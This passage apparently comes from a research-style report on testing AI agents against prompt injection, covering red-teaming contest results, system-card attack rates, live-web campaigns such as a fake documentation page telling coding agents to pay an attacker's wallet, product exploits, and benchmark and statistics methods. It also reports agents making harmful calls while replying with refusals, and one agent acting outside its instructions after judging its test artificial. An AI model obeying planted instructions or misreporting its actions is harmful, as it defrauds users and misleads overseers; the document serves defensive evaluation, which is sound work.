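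The organisers turned off extended reasoning, or "thinking", for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Many people use the other models with thinking on, so the results may not reflect how those models behave in normal use. In a later test, saved attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without it. But on the MCPTox benchmark, turning on thinking made Qwen3 models easier to attack, so the effect may depend on the model or the kind of attack.

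### Why the successes kept coming

The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts for every model, including the most resistant ones. If each model had only a few weaknesses, participants might have used them up, and successes would have become rarer. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, or about once in every 200 attempts, and there was no sign during the contest that these successes would stop.

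Participants could have produced this steady growth without continuing to find new weaknesses. The organisers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but slightly reworded copies still counted. Someone who found a wording that worked could adapt it to one scenario after another. For several models, successes came faster after somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had discovered a method they could reuse.

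Some payloads needed little adapting. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. The researchers think such attacks exploit something most language models share, such as the way developers train them to follow instructions.

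They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rarely true. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. These attacks transferred between companies' models much better than the gradient-optimised text described earlier, which mostly failed outside its own model family.

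A tester who collects attacks on a cheap open model and tries them on a strong one could get a very low success rate and learn little about the strong model. But an attacker who has beaten the strongest model can expect the same text to work on many others.

The reruns also included Gemini 3 Pro, which came out too late for the contest. The saved attacks succeeded 16% of the time against it, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is probably more resistant, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because participants had written some of the attacks specifically for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for Gemini 3 Pro.

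### What developers report about newer models

All 13 models in the contest are now old. For newer models, the main evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's safety tests. The table gives some attack success rates from these cards. Each test uses its own attacks and its own definition of an attempt, so the rates are comparable only within a test.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
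|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's saved attacks | Up to 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's saved attacks | Up to 15 per scenario | Not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | Not stated | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | Not stated | 2.09% |
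| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use with extended thinking | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use with extended thinking | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use with extended thinking | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Gray Swan tested the models with 1,810 attacks saved from its contests in early 2026. The rate is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% measures something different from Gemini 2.5 Pro's identical rate in the earlier contest. Gemini's rate was for single attempts, most of them by people who were still experimenting, whereas every attack in the later test had already worked on some model.

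The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% is a real improvement on these attacks, but the attacks are fixed, and participants wrote them before Astra's release. Developers may also have seen some of them. After the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Gray Swan gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on open models. If it did the same after later contests, a company could have trained its next model on attacks that are now in the test.

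The third row comes from OpenAI's test with GPT-Red, the automated attacker described earlier. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for the previous model. This test favours OpenAI's models because the company trains them against this kind of attacker. Yin and colleagues' independent attacker often succeeded against GPT-6-Luna, another model in the series.

OpenAI's tests also suggest that injections through outside content remain harder to resist than direct ones. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions. It failed about 20 times as often on indirect attacks, though both failure rates were very low. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous model.

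Wallace and colleagues report that the commonly used robustness tests are now too easy for OpenAI's models. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests for this reason, including one that covered search and tool calls. A near-perfect score on such a test may only mean that its attacks are out of date.

The 0.41% rate for Claude Fable 5 comes from a summary by the firm Digital Applied (2026) of the 319-page card that Anthropic published in June. The summary's headline figures don't make clear whether this is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. If it is the share of attempts, an attacker who gets 200 attempts might succeed in a much larger share of scenarios.

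Anthropic writes in the card that Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. But it describes the model as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on agents. On the coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

The Opus 4.6 rows, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February card, show that attack success depends heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even with the safeguards off. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, which would still be far too high for an agent with access to someone's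 bank account.

Google has also reported a result for Gemini 4 Argon on Gray Swan's benchmark. Future AGI, a software vendor, calls it an improvement but still advises developers to treat retrieved text as untrusted on every model. Google says it continuously works to find new kinds of attack on Gemini in Workspace, its office software, and to improve the defences.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives some reason to doubt very low attack success rates for Gemini 4. The benchmark tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor, a security company, says this is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding risks that others miss, but if the claim is right, a success rate of zero on another benchmark may only mean that the attacks were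 weak.

Developers update their models every few months, so these rates go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November. The rates in the table may not hold for those models.

Gray Swan relaunched its contests for agents in October, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a round from 16 to 27 November tested 26 models. Among the 24 that Gray Swan ranked, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The contests collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so these rates may not describe injection alone, and comparing them with the earlier contest's rates wouldn't show whether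 agents have become safer.

### Attacks seen in real use

Contests and system cards measure how often an attack works once someone tries it, but they can't measure how often people try. The security company Zscaler found some evidence of that in two campaigns on the live web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described them in July.

The first campaign used a fake documentation page for a Python library. The page contained hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, supposedly needed to fix an error, and to send the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The second used a fake site with a web address similar to that of DeBank, a popular service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the real DeBank and rank it first.

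Both campaigns included the first stages of an attack, which many experiments skip. The attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings to make agents more likely to find them, and put the instructions where software would read them but people wouldn't see them. A $3 charge might be small enough to pass a spending limit or go unnoticed on a statement.

Zscaler then ran its own agent on the two sites in a sandbox, using 26 language models. Four models made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model was fooled when it could compare the fake with the genuine site. A second source would also help against a false account number in a bill.

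The fact that four of 26 models paid doesn't give an attack success rate for agents in general, because few people may be running those four models, and a company's own agent may have a spending limit or ask for approval before it pays. Mascellino also reports no payment by a real victim's agent. The campaigns are good evidence that criminals are trying these attacks, but not that the attacks have made any money. The fake documentation site also tried to scam human developers, so its owners weren't relying on agents alone.

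Criminals are also working on tools for indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026). Ready-made tools could let people with little skill attempt these attacks, much as they have with phishing. The tools are evidence of what criminals intend to do, but they don't establish that any losses have occurred.

The lack of reported victims is only weak evidence that there have been none. In the Gray Swan contest, thousands of attacks got an agent to do harm and then give the user a normal-looking reply. A user who saw such a reply would have no reason to report anything. Even someone who noticed a strange $3 payment might never connect it to a web page an agent had read.

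### Demonstrations against deployed products

Researchers have also attacked products that people use every day. These demonstrations test the whole product, including its safeguards, and show that an attack is possible. But we can't use them to estimate how often it would succeed against ordinary users, because they involve only a handful of runs and researchers usually publish the attacks that worked.

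In August, Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) described an attack that made xAI's chatbot Grok leak users' full chat histories without the users clicking anything. Adversa AI sells security products for agents. Its demonstration is evidence of a serious flaw in one product, but not evidence that criminals had used it.

Some attacks on agents don't need to manipulate the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether the click came from the user. Another browser extension could therefore fake a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking, because the assistant would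 then read their data silently.

Training a model to distrust outside text wouldn't stop this attack, since the request appears to come from the user. The fix has to be in the ordinary software around the model. However, the attack only works if the user has installed a malicious extension, which is much harder to arrange than posting a comment on a website.

In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, the security researcher veganmosfet (2026) asked Claude Code to summarise a repository that contained only a simple README file. With Fable 5 as the model, the agent could be led to run untrusted code without asking the user. In ten runs, the safety classifiers triggered four times, and the agent refused twice after inspecting the code more carefully. The researcher thought Fable 5 was probably more resistant than Opus 4.8, which had run the code more reliably.

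The other demonstration concerned Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. Auto Mode became the default in mid-August, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026). Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test it against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded.

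Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, then designed an attack specifically for this product, and it worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. In his test, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page, and the page contained no instructions to do anything harmful. The two results are consistent because the firm's result of zero applies to the 72 scenarios it tried, which did not include Rehberger's attack.

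## How should an agent's resistance be tested?

A good test lets an attacker who knows the defence write text wherever a real outsider could, and checks whether the attack changed anything in the environment. It also measures how much ordinary work the agent still completes. The attack success rate means little unless the tester also reports how many attempts the attacker had and how many different attacks they tried.

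### A test procedure

A company preparing to deploy the banking assistant could proceed as follows.

1. List every place where an outsider can write and the agent may later read, such as the body of an email, a payment reference or the description of a supplier's tool.
2. Choose harmful outcomes for each place, and write a program that looks for them in the environment, for example by checking for a payment to the attacker's account. Confirm that the outcome is absent before the attack, and restore the environment before every run.
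3. Test each place separately and then in combination, because the ranking of models can change between injection points, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* found.
4. Give the attacker a full description of the defence and the results of earlier attempts.
5. Fix the number of attempts in advance and report it with the result.
6. Record how far each attack gets: whether the agent read the payload, started to follow it, made the harmful call, completed the change and told the user.
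7. Run ordinary tasks on the same system, with the same settings and no attack, and count the completed tasks and the false alarms.

### Which attacks are realistic

Anyone who can write to a document the agent needs can mislead it, but some of that is ordinary dishonesty rather than prompt injection. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) separate the two by who owns the content. A bystander wrote something the agent merely comes across, such as an unrelated email, while a participant supplies information the task needs, such as a bill or a job application.

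A bystander has no legitimate say in the task, so any harmful goal makes a valid test. A participant's goal counts only if it goes beyond what that person may decide. Job applicants, for example, may describe their own qualifications but may not tell the agent to hire them. A biller may set the amount on its own bill, but an unrelated email that changes the amount is an attack. This rule keeps ordinary fraud out of the injection figures. An agent that pays an inflated bill would still lose the company money, so the company should test for that separately.

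*MetaPI* is a toolkit that turns existing benchmarks of ordinary agent work into injection tests. A language model chooses the injection points and goals, and further checks discard an attack if an outsider couldn't write to the injection point, if the goal isn't harmful, or if the outcome can't be scored clearly. From 150 tasks, the toolkit produced 183 attacks covering 107 of them. A defender could convert a company's own test tasks the same way, but should review the attacks by hand because a language model makes most of the choices.

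### The attacker's knowledge and budget

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much tailoring an attack to a model can change its success rate. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute designed for this model. The testers wrote these attacks using some of the user tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% is the success rate on tasks that weren't used to write the attacks.

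Testers who use a language model to write attacks should report which one, because some models refuse. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to write payloads, only 29% of the attacks succeeded, largely because of refusals. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K3 or Claude Sonnet 5, at least 50% succeeded. Testing with only GPT-5.6 Luna would have considerably underestimated the risk.

### Utility and false alarms

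Tests of an agent's resistance should also measure how many ordinary tasks it completes, because an agent that does nothing resists every attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that a detector reduced attack success in τ-bench, the customer-service simulation, from 56.1% to zero, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 51.7% to 6.9%.

Wang and colleagues measured security, utility and cost together. The table gives some of their results on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and web apps, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent. The attacker had up to 12 rounds to improve each payload.

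| Defence | Attack success | Utility without an attack | Tokens used, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% | 1.0 |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 80.4% | 1.09 |
| Data Sentinel | 41.7% | 77.1% | 1.04 |
| MELON | 35.4% | 65.1% | 1.67 |
| DRIFT | 22.9% | 70.5% | 1.82 |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% | 2.31 |

With only about 50 attacks, a gap of a few percentage points means little. CaMeL also stopped every attack on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but the agent completed none of the ordinary tasks there. Wang and colleagues add that some payloads could not reach the agent properly under CaMeL, which may partly explain its attack success rates of zero.

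For detectors and action checks, the tester should decide how many false alarms are acceptable and set the threshold to match. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a language-model judge that, at its default setting, blocked 6% of legitimate tool calls and missed the only real attack, though one attack is far too few to measure its detection rate.

### How many trials are enough

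Suppose that none of 300 independent attacks succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099.

At 95% confidence, the tester can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. After n trials without a success, this limit is approximately 3/n. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials.

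Many published reports of zero successes are based on fewer trials. *DefenseComposer* (2026) notes that no successes in 40 runs leaves an upper limit of 8.8% on the success rate, and *Learning to Inject* gives a limit of 2.6% for no successes in 144 cases. Both use the Wilson interval, a slightly more cautious method that would give 1.3% for 300 trials.

These limits apply to a single attempt. Even if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Hofer and colleagues report such a measure, Success@N, which is the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate searches succeeds.

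CAISI tried attacks with five goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. Extrapolating from the 57% average would have predicted almost 100%, but some goals were much harder to achieve than others. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each goal separately. One of the five goals was to send a harmless email and another was to run a malicious program, so their average is a poor guide to the likely damage.

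If a tester has run the same attack n times and the agent resisted r of them, the chance that it would resist all of k attempts can be estimated as

C(r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) uses this estimator for the chance that k trials all succeed. For example, if an attack worked in 10 of 50 runs, the agent would resist five attempts in a row about 31% of the time. The attacker would get through at least once in the other 69%, even though the rate per attempt is only 20%. This calculation covers repeats of one payload, and an attacker who revises it may do better.

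All these formulas can mislead when trials share a payload. Suppose the 300 attacks were really 10 payloads, each tried on 30 user tasks. If a payload either works on every task or fails on every task, the test has only 10 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%. Most real cases are less extreme. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

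where m is the number of trials per payload and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With a correlation of 0.1, which is an invented figure, the 300 trials would be worth about 77, and the limit would be about 4%.

Sharing of this kind is common. *Render Before Reading* runs 910 trials per model, using seven templates on each of 130 pairs of tasks. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) accounts for shared material by resampling whole attacker goals and user contexts, instead of single trials, 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. The spread of those results gives the confidence interval. This doesn't work if no attack succeeded, because no resample will contain a success either. The tester needs more distinct payloads instead.

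### DecodingTrust-Agent

Most companies can't safely attack their live email or payment systems, so they need realistic copies. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated environments in 14 domains, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Their automated attacker can plant payloads in tool descriptions, in skills, in the environment or in several of these at once. Programs check the environment's final state.

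The benchmark has 1,998 indirect attacks and 2,806 ordinary tasks. Each row of the table is a model running in a particular agent framework.

| Framework | Model | Indirect attack success | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 85.3% |
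| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 80.8% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 86.3% |

These figures measure how well attacks transfer. The attacker had up to ten rounds to defeat an agent running on GPT-5.1, and the benchmark includes only the attacks that worked. The 55.7% for Gemini 3 Pro is the share of those attacks that also worked on Gemini. An attacker who wrote new payloads for Gemini might succeed more often, while one without a collection of proven attacks might succeed less often.

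Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw reduced attack success by 11 percentage points with little loss of utility, although the earlier measurements in *Weighing the Envelope* had found no significant difference between frameworks. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that a model's result in one framework will hold in another.

Chen and colleagues also found that attacks through tool descriptions usually worked better than attacks through environment content. With Gemini 3 Pro, tool-description attacks succeeded 63.4% of the time and environment attacks 26.7%. The two types used different payloads and goals, so location may not explain the whole gap. Combining injection points often raised the success rate. With GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's framework, tool attacks succeeded 50.1% of the time, and attacks that used both a tool and the environment succeeded 65.6% of the time.

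Agents in the OpenAI and Google frameworks often carried out a harmful call and then refused the request in their reply. Anyone who scored only the reply would have counted these runs as safe.

### ToolHazard's results

*ToolHazard* reduces the work of building test environments by having language models write them. Mou and colleagues put the cost at about $0.59 per environment and $0.05 per attack. The benchmark has 87 long tasks in 28 environments. It wraps each attacker's request in six fixed templates, and the choice of template greatly changed the results.

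| Model | Lowest attack success over six templates | Highest attack success over six templates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.7% | 43.2% |

For the first four models, the same template had the lowest attack success rate. It was a combination of tricks that older benchmarks had used, and a test with only that template would have made all four models look safe. Switching to a single newer template wouldn't solve the problem, because the most effective template differed between models. All of these templates are fixed attacks, and a search could find stronger ones.

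Attacks also succeeded substantially more often when tools returned free text than when they returned structured data. A test that converts a company's real data into another format could therefore give the wrong attack success rate.

Language models also wrote the programs that score the runs, which agreed with human reviewers in more than 95% of sampled cases. An error rate of a few percent hardly affects a result of 59%, but it could exceed a result of 1.2%. Each program awards partial credit, so an attack that meets half of its conditions counts as half a success.

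### ANGLER

*ToolHazard* leaves out browser agents. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers them, combining an adaptive attacker with REEF, a benchmark with nine simulated websites. For each run, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, a second checks whether the attacker's change is still in place at the end, and a third checks whether a harmful change appeared and then disappeared.

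The attacker first tries a wide range of attacks, then uses a language model to revise the promising ones, especially near misses, in which the agent made the harmful change but the change didn't last. If the agent never saw the payload, the attacker changes the payload's position or timing. If the agent saw it but didn't click, the attacker changes its wording or appearance.

This attacker made 100 attempts per website against each of eight models and succeeded 20.4% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that chose at random from the valid attacks. These rates count every attempt, including early exploration, so they don't show how often a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. The share of user tasks completed fell from 61.9% without attacks to 44.4% with the adaptive ones.

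With adaptation, the rate rose from 25.4% to 41.2% for GPT-4o, but only from 11.6% to 14.6% for Qwen3-VL. When Huang and colleagues repeated the adaptive test twice on Qwen3-VL, they got 12.1% and 11.0%, so a single run on that model isn't enough to distinguish the benefit from chance.

Many agents that clicked on planted content never finished the attacker's task. Pop-ups attracted a click in 52.4% of attempts and achieved the attacker's goal in 17.1%. *AdaptiveVPI* separates diversion, engagement and compromise because an agent can engage with an attack without completing it.

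No kind of attack planted in web pages succeeded more than 0.5% of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol or more than 2.3% against Claude Sonnet 5.5, the two newest models. Their overall attack success rates, 9.7% and 15.2%, came almost entirely from direct injection, in which the attacker adds text to the user's own instruction. An outsider usually can't do that, so a company worried about malicious web pages should use the figures for web page attacks. Those figures may be too low, however, because a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the revised attacks and could choose only from options the benchmark allowed.

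### How a test can mislead

The most common error is relying on static payloads. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that all five benchmarks it examined used template attacks, and warns that these create a false sense of security. In the IterInject tests on InjecAgent, Chen and colleagues recorded 635 successes in 992 cases, but only 19 came from the starting payload. The rest required revision after feedback, and success came in about the third round on average.

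Defences that look similarly strong against existing attacks can perform very differently against new ones. *Indirect Prompt Injections* compares PromptArmor, which finds and removes suspected injections, with a sanitiser that rewrites the whole tool output. On AgentDojo's Slack suite, existing attacks succeeded 8% of the time against PromptArmor and never against the sanitiser. After the researchers added deceptive templates and an attacker that knew the defence, the total success rate rose to 75.5% against PromptArmor and 30% against the sanitiser.

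A weak agent can also seem safe because it is unable to complete the attacker's task. In the DecodingTrust-Agent results, GPT-OSS-120B had a lower attack success rate than GPT-5.4, but it completed less than half as many ordinary tasks. AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as a plain user request. The check works for a task like booking a hotel, but not for openly harmful goals, which nearly all of Chen, Liu and colleagues' agents refused when asked directly. For those goals, the tester needs harmless tasks that require similar steps.

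Language-model judges can mistake intent for success, as TAP's judge did on AgentDojo, but a careful judge can be much more accurate. In an audit of 100 agent runs described in *SynChain* (2026), human reviewers agreed with the judge on 96, and in the other four the judge had counted a failed attack as a success. The choice of judge can also substantially change the results of jailbreak tests. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), eight evaluators scored the same responses and produced success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two Claude models.

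Even a program can count an attack as successful too early. Wang and colleagues' toolkit counts a request for the harmful tool call as a success, whether or not the call works. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) uses a stricter rule. An attack meant to plant a flaw in a company's code succeeds only if the altered code reaches the company's repository. Reviewers also read every transcript and recorded whether the agent had warned the user. This takes more work, but it separates attempted actions from actual damage.

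Some benchmarks give the attacker access that no outsider would have. Agent Security Bench added malicious tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that the success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3% when the agent could choose its own tools. The paper also describes AgentDojo payloads that overwrote the bill the agent was supposed to pay, which made the user's task impossible even for an agent that ignored the attack. After corrections to these payloads and to some overly strict scoring, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

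Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched 1,680 runs of a different kind of safety test for signs that the model had recognised it, and the clear cases usually accompanied a refusal or other safe behaviour. But in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), one agent that decided its task was artificial then tried actions outside its instructions. A tester can make the environment more realistic but can't confirm that the model was fooled, because searching transcripts finds only the cases where a model states its suspicion.
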